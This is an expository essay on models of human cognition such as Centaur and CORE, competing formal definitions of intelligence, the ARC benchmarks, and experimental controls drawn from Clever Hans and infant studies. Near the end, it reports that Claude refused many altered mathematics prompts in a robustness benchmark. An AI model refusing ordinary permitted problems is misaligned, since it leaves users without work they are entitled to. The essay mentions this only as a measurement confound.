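In August 2026, Oh and Gobet (2026) reported a larger test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They fine-tuned fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 by much the same method, then blanked out the details of what participants saw and won, keeping the layout of the text and the record of choices. Across about thirty experiments, this removed 75.7 per cent of the information the models had learned. Models that relied only on runs of button presses would have lost little. The figure probably overstates how much the models use the details, because they fell below chance, which suggests that the strange text also misled them. But the result rules out the strongest version of the shortcut charge, that such models ignore the experiment and use only the choices.

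### Predicting a choice and producing behaviour

A bad model can predict behaviour well. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and these rates swap after 50 of 100 rounds. A sensible player notices within a few rounds and changes machines once. The rule "they will do whatever they did last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But the rule would never change machines if it played the game by itself.

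Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used this game to show the difference between predicting the next choice and producing a whole sequence. When Centaur played alone, it had only a weak tendency to switch machines, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without fine-tuning predicted choices less well but switched more convincingly. The comparison, however, was with a simple learning model, not recorded human play.

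They also tested Centaur on a task in which people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect, although Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored much as people do on the same task. The two teams used different measures, which may explain the disagreement. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur kept using the old rule after a rule change far more often than people do.

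Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, tested Centaur further from its training data. In their memory test, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, *Science* reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (July 2025). They could also prompt it to respond in a millisecond.

People's short-term memory runs out after about seven digits, and a model that explained human memory would contain a limit that works in the same way. That limit would let it predict how people do with longer lists, or when they have to do sums while remembering. Centaur learned how people behave in psychologists' tests, but it has no such limit to base its predictions on when the test changes.

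### What a theory rules out

Orr and colleagues expect that a language model fine-tuned on invented data would fit it well, even if the data showed people remembering long lists better than short ones or recalling memories more easily as time passes. No serious theory of memory would allow either result. If they are right, Centaur's success tells us little about minds, because the same method would have succeeded whatever people were like. Anyone could test this prediction by fine-tuning a model on such data.

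They also complain that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every human choice it learned from. That overstates the case, since fine-tuning changed only the 105 million newly added parameters, or about ten per choice. However, ten per choice still gives the model a great deal of freedom to fit the data.

In a second paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) deny that Centaur does 160 different things. They imagine a demon that can describe perfectly what any agent does in any experiment, including the procedure it follows. The demon would always describe Centaur as reading the start of a story about somebody in an experiment and continuing it. If it compared the experiments two at a time, it would find that Centaur does the same thing in both experiments of all 12,720 pairs. Orr and colleagues conclude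 that Centaur reads experiments but does not participate in them. They are right about that, but it does not settle whether Centaur could help to explain people. Someone who forecasts a friend's moves at cards is not playing either, and may forecast well because they understand how the friend thinks.

### LAPITHS and the structure of the mind

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference between matching human behaviour and working the way people do. They call a model functional if it produces the right outputs by any means, and structural if it also works under the constraints of the thing it represents. No model can be structural in every respect, because only the thing itself meets all of its constraints, so researchers have to choose which ones matter.

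For the two-step task, Da Pelo and colleagues took four constraints from psychologists' theories of how people learn from reward. The model should:

- adjust its estimates after each reward (weight one third);
- value a ship by combining the flight odds with the value of each planet (one third);
- keep the first choice in memory until the reward arrives (one sixth);
- remember only three or four things at once (one sixth).

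Centaur met only the requirement to keep the first choice in memory, so it scored 0.17 for structure. It scored 0.37 for generality, because it can neither see nor move, and 0.96 for how closely it matched people. The overall plausibility score is

0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

The structure score depends heavily on the choice of constraints. The psychologists' model of the two-step task incorporates most of these theories, yet it predicts people worse than Centaur does (0.61 against 0.51, where lower is better). The score therefore measures agreement with current theory, which may be wrong, rather than with the mind itself. Da Pelo and colleagues also denied that Centaur learns during the task, because its parameters stay fixed. But its predictions change as the record of rewards grows, which another judge might count as learning.

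Da Pelo and colleagues also argued that a close match is easy to achieve. Five general-purpose language models without Centaur's special training scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on 300 decisions in the two-step task. But they had given these models a file of the rewards, including those for the current round, which participants could not know. When they withheld that information, two of the models scored 0.67 and 0.69, which is close to guessing. Their comparison with brain scans is no stronger, since the models' instructions included a sample scan.

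Binz and colleagues reported that people took longer over the choices about which Centaur was less certain, and presented this as evidence that the model captured more than the choices themselves. Da Pelo and colleagues' best criticism is that any model that predicts choices accurately will be uncertain where people are divided, and people are slower there. The match with reaction times therefore adds no evidence about mechanism.

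### The case for large models

Wilka Carvalho and Andrew Lampinen argued in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) that the small theories the critics prefer also have a serious weakness. Psychologists simplify a task until they can control everything in it, then write a theory that fits the results. Nobody knows whether the theory will still hold when people have many things to look at, many possible actions and a lifetime of knowledge to draw on.

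The third row of the table above is a small example. The psychologists' model for that test had learned its parameter values from a task with two slot machines. With a third machine added, it scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 expected from random guessing. A theory that predicts so poorly after such a small change to the task is unlikely to explain how people choose a career.

Carvalho and Lampinen want researchers to keep controlled experiments and simple theories, but also to study people in more natural settings and build models that work in those settings. Researchers can then take such a model apart to find out which principles it depends on. If a small theory fails outside the laboratory, they can look in the larger model for what the theory left out.

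A critic can answer that most cognitive scientists want to understand one property at a time, not model everything. A large model that gets that property wrong, as the networks that relied on texture instead of shape did, is little use to them. This is a fair defence of the experiments, but it does not show that a theory built on them will generalise. Carvalho and Lampinen's argument also supports Centaur less than it might seem to, because Psych-101 is a very large collection of the same simplified tasks, written out as text.

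### What prediction is good for

People are inconsistent, so no theory can predict them perfectly. A psychologist whose theory has a prediction error of 0.56 needs to know how much lower the error could go. Oh and Gobet think that models like Centaur are useful mainly for estimating this limit. Such a model shows only the minimum improvement that is possible. If its error is 0.44, the theory has missed regularities that account for at least the difference of 0.12, and a better model might find more.

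The estimate can be trusted only for familiar kinds of experiment. On new participants in Psych-101, eight of their models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, scored within 0.028 of one another, so they all appeared to have reached the limit. On eighteen new experiments, the same models' scores spanned 0.244. Only three of their fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on the new experiments, although all fourteen had beaten it on Psych-101.

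A predictive model can also suggest hypotheses. For example, Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain how participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. It suggested that people choose the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This strategy fitted the choices better than the three in the original study, but Centaur fitted them better still, scoring 72.5 on a standard measure of misfit against the strategy's 181.7.

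They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the new strategy got wrong. In each, the person had picked the product that a more reliable expert had favoured, even though it had fewer good ratings. So they replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of the two rules, and the misfit fell to 71.7. Centaur's predictions helped them find where the theory failed, but the explanation is the formula that combines the two rules.

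Other researchers have used networks in the same way. Oh and Gobet describe a network, trained on about 13,000 gambles, that found regularities in people's choices that all 21 existing theories had missed. Another network, trained on 82.8 million moves in a board game, exposed faults in a model of how people look ahead.

Finally, Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur in place of a pilot study, to find which design would produce the largest effect or how many participants it would need. A stand-in does not have to explain behaviour, but it does have to behave like a participant without being given a real person's choices. Namazova and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because an experimenter relying on Centaur might conclude that the effect they were looking for did not exist. Researchers are still trying to build better stand-ins. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict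 Human Behaviour* (2026) describes one trained partly on 63 text-only studies from fields such as management and psychology.

### A smaller model from the same researchers

The researchers who built Centaur do not appear to have answered their critics point by point. But in October 2026 two of those researchers published a paper that groups Centaur with models that "remain black-box engines" (Binz and Schulz, 2026). *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* presents a different kind of model, CORE, built from principles that psychologists already accepted. CORE has 452,608 adjustable numbers, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur.

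CORE reads the record of a session into a stack of memories and predicts the next button press from what it retrieves. Each memory changes according to a rule that is, in outline,

new memory = forgetting × old memory + learning rate × (what happened − what the memory predicted)

With no forgetting and a learning rate of 0.5, a memory that predicts 60 points from a machine that gives 80 raises its prediction to 70. An event that the memory already predicts does not change it. Forgetting and the learning rate both depend on the context, so the model can discard stored information when a new game begins.

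Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to 7 million choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201, a dataset of 208,021 participants that *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced as a successor to Psych-101. On sessions not used to fit it, CORE scored about 0.44 per choice and Centaur about 0.65, where lower is better. The gap probably overstates CORE's advantage, because CORE was fitted to other people's sessions in the same experiments, and Binz and Schulz do not mention retraining Centaur on them.

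The more important difference is that they could remove one principle at a time and see what CORE could no longer do. They simulated the experiments and checked whether the model reproduced 67 effects that the original studies had reported, such as people taking more risks in some contexts than in others. The full model reproduced 50. Without forgetting, it reproduced 42, mainly losing effects that depend on the current round or context. With one memory instead of a stack, it reproduced 22 and lost most of the effects that require learning during the experiment.

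These comparisons link particular causes to particular effects, which Centaur's scores never did, but they are still facts about CORE. To explain people, researchers would have to find a condition that changes how people forget and check that the same effects disappear. CORE also failed to show planning in one of the three two-step experiments and did worst on language and social judgement, which Binz and Schulz attribute to its lack of knowledge about the world outside the laboratory. They concede that its principles are interpretable but its computations are not, because training rather than a theory determined what it stores and when it forgets.

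## Whether intelligence can be defined and measured

Binz and Schulz's explanation of choices in laboratory games can be checked without a definition of intelligence, but explaining intelligence itself seems to require one. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) argue in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* that until people agree on a definition, no test can determine whether a system is intelligent. Several researchers have proposed definitions precise enough to calculate with, at least in principle, but different definitions can lead to different conclusions about which of two systems is more intelligent.

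### Achieving goals

The best-known formal definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. After surveying about 70 informal definitions, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its intelligence. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, that returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string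 has high complexity. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is limited.

The weight 2^−K halves with each extra digit, so an environment that needs 10 digits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 11 has a weight of 1/2,048. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because of Occam's razor. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that try simple explanations first.

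Deep Blue scores low on this measure because it earns a high reward in chess and almost none elsewhere. A crude program that records which actions have earned reward after each observation, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. AIXI, an ideal agent that weighs every possible environment, gets the top score, but no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score.

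Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not also be a test. Mathematicians have a good definition of a random sequence, for example, but check real sequences only for particular patterns. A more serious problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length by no more than a fixed amount, but that can be enough to reorder the simplest environments, which receive most of the weight. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a contrived choice of language could put AIXI near the bottom of the scale and an ordinary program near the top.

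### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought that researchers should not measure intelligence by skill at all, because developers can buy skill. Given enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, a system can excel at almost any single task. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, its score on each task is

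skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by how much people value each one.

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the new and relevant information it receives during training, and information that a slow learner needs repeated is counted each time. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the solution goes beyond both what the system started with and the simplest rule that fits its training examples.

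Chollet illustrates that last term with a program that learns to label points on a line. It is given two examples, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true", and the simplest rule that fits them is that numbers above zero are true. That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, though it would have needed more space.

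Chollet also rejected Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring every possible mind on one absolute scale. He thought intelligence could sensibly be tested only on the limited range of tasks that people are good at.

Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that Chollet's definition would count adults as less intelligent than children, because children learn some things faster. Chen also points out that learning curves can cross. One student may learn 90 per cent of a subject quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly and finishes first, so their ranking depends on the level of mastery the examiner chooses. Both objections are fair, but Chen is wrong to say that the definition assumes unlimited data. Chollet's formula divides by the amount of data a system has learned from, so needing more data lowers the score.

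### Predicting

David Gamez, a computer scientist at Middlesex University, objects to measuring intelligence by rewards. Suppose two agents work out the same plan for moving a heavy rock, but only one is strong enough to carry it out. A reward-based measure ranks the stronger agent higher, although the two are equally intelligent. In *P*, Gamez (2025) therefore defines intelligence by prediction. He wants a scale that works for people, animals and machines, and on which it makes sense to call one system twice as intelligent as another.

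An earlier version, in Gamez's *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), shows how such a score works. At each moment the agent assigns probabilities to what its sensors and internal states could register next. A formula compares these with the actual probabilities and gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a complete mismatch. An agent that is certain of what happens next gets 1, and one that gives it a probability of one half gets about 0.46. Gamez adds up the matches and multiplies the total by a measure of how complicated the predictions are, so an agent scores little by predicting that a blank wall will stay blank. Two almost identical environments count roughly as one.

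Gamez pointed out that a program could fill its memory with counters that go up by one at every step, predict them all perfectly, and score well without learning anything about the world. Counting only the internal states that depend on the environment might close this loophole. Chen objects more broadly that a weather forecasting system predicts well, but few people would call it intelligent. Someone who foresees rain but leaves the umbrella at home predicts as well as someone who takes it. Chen's own definition therefore adds the ability to benefit from predictions, which brings back something very like reward.

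Researchers who measure predictability can also deny that current systems are intelligent. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) divide the information that successive states of a system share by the total information in them. Two coins that always land the same way share one bit out of two, which gives one half, the maximum for any non-quantum system. A simulated double pendulum scored about 0.48 and a simulated running robot 0.33, so the score does not measure intelligence. They add that an intelligent system must also learn, monitor how well its learning is working, and change what it can sense and do when the learning is not working well. They conclude from these added requirements, not from the measurements, that present AI systems can act but are not intelligent.

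### Two invented systems

A small example shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose two programs play card games. Almanac comes with detailed strategy guides to two games, while Novice knows little more than the rules and learns by playing. Suppose also that these games are the only environments, and that their complexities are 2 and 3 digits, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/8. (Real games would need much longer programs.) Almanac earns a reward of 0.8 in each game. Novice earns 0.6 in each because it loses many early hands.

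To apply Chollet's measure, suppose both programs reach a skill of 0.8. Almanac's guides contain nine tenths of the solution, and it has to be shown the remaining tenth six times. Novice starts with one tenth and learns the rest on the first attempt.

| | Almanac | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in each game | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Universal intelligence | **0.30** | **0.225** |
| Skill after practice | 0.8 | 0.8 |
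| Generalisation difficulty | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Priors + experience | 0.9 + 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.9 |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | **0.03** | **0.40** |

Almanac is more intelligent by one definition, and Novice by the other. Legg and Hutter could fairly reply that their sum covers every environment, not just two. If we add a third game with a weight of 1/4, and Almanac has no guide to it and earns only 0.1 while Novice again earns 0.6, Almanac's total becomes 0.325 and Novice's becomes 0.375. But the two definitions can still disagree when more environments are included, because a program whose developer wrote guides to all the simplest ones would have a high Υ and a low score for efficiency. That program would be the better partner for tonight's game, but a program that learns efficiently would be more useful for studying how learning is possible.

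### What a score stands for

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before anyone tested a language model, since nobody can see intelligence or anxiety directly. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how to judge tests of such properties by their construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the property it is said to measure. They recommended checking whether the score behaves as the property should. If a brilliant physicist did badly on an intelligence test, for example, people would blame the test. Gamez notes that an octopus has no career to compare with its score, so no comparable check exists for it.

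A system's benchmark score can rise without any improvement in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose a system can work out the answers to 40 per cent of one kind of question, and 30 of the 100 questions on a benchmark have leaked into its training data. It gets those 30 right from memory and works out about 28 of the other 70, so it scores 58 instead of 40 without being any better at that kind of question. The same thing can also happen if developers train a system on thousands of questions of the same type, or if the test allows a shortcut, as the Winograd schemas did. Gignac and Szodorai, in *Defining intelligence*, compare this with the difference between intelligence and achievement in people, and call for a discipline of "AI metrics" that would check the validity of tests for machines, as psychologists do with tests for people.

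### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published his definition with a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A typical rule might be that scattered blue squares all slide towards a red line.

ARC's puzzles were meant to isolate the ability to learn something new from very little. They therefore use only knowledge that people may be born with, according to a theory in developmental psychology: that the world contains objects that persist, that some of them have goals, and that there are small numbers and simple shapes and distances. The puzzles contain no words or learned symbols such as arrows, so wide reading should not help. But an ARC score is only the share of puzzles solved. It doesn't account for how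 much a system practised on similar puzzles beforehand, which Chollet's formula would count against the system.

| Version | What it contains | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | About 20% (2020 contest) | Above 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | 24% (2025 contest) | 91% (2026 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | Below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |

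For years, scores on the original ARC-AGI puzzles hardly rose. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist brute force. The winner of its 2025 contest scored 24.03 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the 2026 results, published on 4 December, the winner scored 91.25 per cent and three other teams passed 85. Anyone can run the winning programs offline, so they did not win by calling a large company's model.

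ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with video games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, and a system's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. People solved all 135 games at the launch in March, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder. By then models had passed 90 per cent on the original puzzles. A general ability to pick up new skills should have carried over to the games, so either the original puzzles tested something narrower than their name suggests, or the games required something extra.

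Memory partly explained GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In July OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game that GPT-5.6 Sol finished with the new settings, though no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. The model itself had not changed, so its low score had partly reflected the test's set-up.

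The newer GPT-6 Astra shows the same gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports a score of 62.7 per cent, at a cost of 26,000 dollars, with a standard set-up in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With an adapter that preserves its reasoning, it scored 99.9 per cent, according to EconoTimes (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100 per cent with the adapter.

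The higher figure is the better comparison with people, who do not forget their reasoning after each move. By Chollet's definition, a system includes whatever it uses to update its own state, so the model with the adapter and the same model with only its notes are two different systems. Both scores are correct, but anyone who quotes one has to specify which system it describes.

The cost is harder to interpret. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost against performance and treats efficiency as part of intelligence, but Chollet's formula does not divide by dollars. A system could be cheap to run because its developers had spent a lot of money training it on similar games, and the formula would penalize it heavily for that practice.

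The rising scores are good evidence of a real ability, because the competition keeps some games hidden to prevent memorisation and a system cannot reach a high score by trying every possible action. The scores are weaker evidence of efficient learning in Chollet's sense, because nobody outside the companies knows how much related practice the models had.

### Crane's objection

GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for decades, while it was still struggling with children's-style puzzle games. Tim Crane, a philosopher at the Central European University in Vienna, thinks there is no answer to how intelligent such a system is. In Arnold's interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), Crane says that "intelligent" is a word of assessment, like "moral" or "rational". A person can think or act intelligently or unintelligently,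 and what counts as intelligent depends on the situation. Somebody who is poor at mathematics may be very shrewd about other people. Researchers who use "intelligence" to mean performance on IQ tests have chosen a narrow meaning for the word, and have not discovered what intelligence is.

Crane concludes that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to find and build into machines. He also denies that there is a scale of intelligence running from a bacterium to the philosopher David Chalmers, and so he rejects the idea of superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) finds that forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" assume a similar scale. If intelligences cannot be ranked, there is no quantity that could grow exponentially.

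People who propose formal measures concede much of this. Chollet ties intelligence to a chosen set of tasks, and Gamez says that an agent's score is always relative to the environments used to test it. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, goes further and defines intelligence relative to a single concept. In one of Ng's examples, pigeons can learn within a month to sort breast-cancer slides with up to 95 per cent accuracy, but they cannot write software.

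One system can still be more intelligent than another if it does better at everything people care about. Otherwise the ranking depends on how the abilities are weighted, as it did with Almanac and Novice. A single number is also less arbitrary if abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor called g. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a similar pattern across several hundred language models. But the pattern describes how scores vary within a group. It does not show that people and models share one underlying quantity, and the mathematician that cannot finish a puzzle game suggests that they may not.

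Crane's argument from assessment is weaker than the argument about ranking. "Healthy" is also a word of assessment, yet doctors can measure aspects of health such as blood pressure. People use their values to decide which abilities deserve to be called intelligent, but whether a system has one of those abilities is a question of fact. Crane himself accepts that there is a real question about what human cognitive capacities are.

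### The example of temperature

Sciences have often started with a rough idea and improved it by measuring. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication. Scientists replace an everyday concept with a more exact one and judge the replacement by its usefulness, not its truth. Chen uses Carnap's method to compare definitions of intelligence and mentions temperature as an example.

People could tell hot from cold long before they had thermometers. Early instrument makers marked the points at which water freezes and boils and divided the distance between them into equal parts. But thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings between those points. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read about 44, and nobody could say which was right without already knowing the temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers with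 one another and preferred those that stayed consistent when he varied how he made them. Air thermometers were more consistent than most liquid ones. Later that decade William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, used Carnot's theory of heat engines to define a scale that did not depend on any particular substance.

Scientists began measuring temperature before they had a correct definition of it, and the definition came out of the measuring. This suggests that researchers don't have to agree on what intelligence is before they can study it.

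The example of temperature is a weaker reply to Crane, for two reasons. First, people mostly agreed about which of two things was hotter before anyone measured it, and heat flows from the hotter to the colder, which gives a check that does not depend on opinion. There is no similar way to tell whether a pigeon is more intelligent than a chess program. Second, measurement changed the everyday idea. In the 1760s Joseph Black noticed that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting warmer, and the old notion of hotness split into two quantities, heat and temperature. Carnap thought that "probability" also covered two concepts. Careful work on intelligence could just as easily end with several measures that have little to do with one another, which would support Crane's view.

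### One ability at a time

For most purposes, the scientific study of intelligence does not need a single definition of it. Biologists have explained how cells divide without agreeing on a definition of life. Levesque asked how a physical thing can produce a given intelligent behaviour, and Marr studied how the brain combines the views from two eyes. Neither question requires a general definition of intelligence. Sritriratanarak and Garcia do want a general definition and build it from learning, knowledge and reasoning, but researchers could study each of these abilities whether or not they accept the definition.

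Testing abilities one at a time reduces the problem of construct validity but doesn't remove it. Planning is easier to define than intelligence, so it is easier to say what would count as a shortcut on a planning test. But such a test can be as misleading as a test of intelligence.

Some claims do need a general concept of intelligence. Newell and Simon's hypothesis is about "general intelligent action", which they defined by the scope of human behaviour, so nobody could test it against a machine without deciding how much of that scope the machine has to cover. Testing a company's claim to have built general intelligence requires the same decision. A list of skills would also leave out the ability to acquire new ones. Chollet's definition is most useful as an account of that ability, which researchers can study without deciding whether to call it intelligence.

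## Experiments that could test an explanation of intelligence

Researchers who study one ability at a time still have to find out how a system does it, and several explanations may fit the same high score. An experiment can distinguish between two explanations only where they predict different results. The researcher has to find such a case, change the one thing the explanations disagree about, and keep everything else the same. Psychologists learned to do this with animals and babies, who cannot describe their own thinking. Their most famous case is the horse Clever Hans.

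### Clever Hans

In Germany in 1904, a horse called Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. He could apparently add, read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music. He did this even when his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was away, which seemed to rule out a trick, and an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine.

The horse Hans either worked out the answers or got them from the people around him. Both explanations predict a correct answer whenever the questioner knows it, so the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran tests, described in *Clever Hans*, in which nobody present knew the answer. Von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. He got 3 of 31 sums right. After each one, the two men repeated the sum with both knowing the total, and Hans got 29 of 31 right. Because the two kinds of trial alternated, tiredness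 or bad temper could not explain the difference.

Pfungst then looked for the source of the answers. He fitted Hans with large blinders, and the horse answered correctly in 2 of the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner and in 89 per cent of the 56 where he could. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had misled people because Hans strained to see round them. He was right in 72 per cent of the trials where nobody could be sure what he had seen. Von Osten counted those as trials without sight, so Hans seemed not to need to see anyone.

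Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found that questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, then jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number, which was when Hans stopped. Hans answered wrongly when Pfungst deliberately held back the jerk, and Pfungst could stop the horse at any number by making it deliberately. The whispered sums had shown only that Hans could not add. Pfungst could explain how Hans answered once he could control the tapping through his own head movements.

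### What AI researchers could borrow

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that people who test AI systems mostly skip these steps. She made the case in a 2025 keynote at a leading AI conference, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, and in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She wants researchers to watch for their own habit of seeing human qualities in machines, control for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour, and vary their test questions. She also wants them to be curious about mechanisms, ask whether a system failed for some reason unrelated to the ability being tested, study errors, and publish negative results.

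Her example of good practice is a long dispute over whether babies prefer characters who help others. In 2007 psychologists showed infants a puppet struggling up a hill. One character pushed it up, another pushed it down, and nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top but not when it was pushed down. When they moved the bounce to the scene where the climber was pushed down, the infants preferred the character who pushed it down. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the infants split evenly. One of the original researchers replied in 2015 that the new puppets had not clearly seemed to be trying to climb. In 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

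Mitchell's group asked AI models to solve simple puzzles in the style of ARC and to state the rule they had used. When a model's answer was right, its rule was the intended one only about 70 per cent of the time, against about 90 per cent for people. Some models treated the number codes for colours as quantities, which nobody looking at the coloured grids could have done. A model may not have followed the rule it stated, though Mitchell found that the stated rules nearly always matched the answers. The models in her study are now old, but the reason for checking the rule as well as the answer does not depend on which models she tested.

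Animals have also solved tasks in ways that experimenters did not intend. *Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) describes chimpanzees that learned to pick the picture matching one they had just seen, and were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Control tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about particular pictures, with no general idea of matching. Pigeons in a similar task memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures and switched to a general rule when there were several hundred. Two benchmarks that seem to test the same ability might therefore encourage different strategies if one has more kinds of question than the other.

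### Changing the task

A model that has seen a question before may remember the answer. Rewording the question is one way to catch this, and it did so with the Winograd sentences. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a test that combines rewording with small edits that change the meaning, such as replacing "doubled" with "halved". After such an edit, a model that relies on memory will probably give the old answer and one that reasons will give a new one.

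Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, applied this idea to whole documents. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, while keeping the order of events and the arithmetic consistent. All nine models they tested scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on reasoning questions whose answers had changed.

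The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 95.7 per cent of all the questions right on the real documents and 92.3 per cent on the invented ones. By itself, a drop like this would fit the theory that models recall the real answer instead of reasoning. But if they did, their mistakes should be the real answers, and only 1 to 3 per cent of the mistakes on reasoning questions were. Familiar names clearly help, but remembered answers explain very little of the performance.

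Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model, lost 7.8 points on the reasoning questions whose answers had changed, a larger drop than five of the eight weaker models had. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports on a different test, in which altered mathematics problems lowered the scores of every open-weight model it tested. Leading commercial models mostly handled the changes, except Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. A refusal doesn't show whether a model could have solved the problem, which is why Mitchell wants researchers to ask what caused a failure.

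### Changing the training

Researchers can control everything a neural network reads, which is impossible with what a child hears. Linguists can use this control to test explanations of how children learn which sentences to avoid. Young children say things like "Mom laughed the baby" and later stop, although adults rarely correct them. One explanation, preemption, is that they keep hearing "Mom made the baby laugh" where the shorter form would have done, and conclude that the shorter form is wrong. Another, entrenchment, is that every ordinary use of "laugh", including "the baby laughed", is evidence against the odd one. Studies of people have struggled to separate the two for about 40 years because all the evidence that matters for preemption also counts for entrenchment.

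Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, trained small language models on about five million utterances from conversations between children and their carers. For each of six verbs, they prepared two versions of this text. One version omitted every sentence of the "made her laugh" type (99 for "laugh"), and the other omitted the same number of sentences that used the verb in other ways. The verb was equally rare in both, so only the kind of evidence differed.

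Preemption predicts that a model that has never read "made her laugh" should find "laughed her" more likely. If all uses count equally, removing "made her laugh" should make no difference. Wang and colleagues trained five networks on each version of the text, 60 in all, and mostly found that removing "made her laugh" made "laughed her" less likely, the opposite of what preemption predicts. They suggest that the networks had learned that the two patterns go together. Many verbs allow both, as in "she boiled the water" and "she got the water to boil", so a sentence of one type is evidence for the other. When they deleted the "made her laugh" pattern for all verbs at once, they found a weak effect in the direction of preemption.

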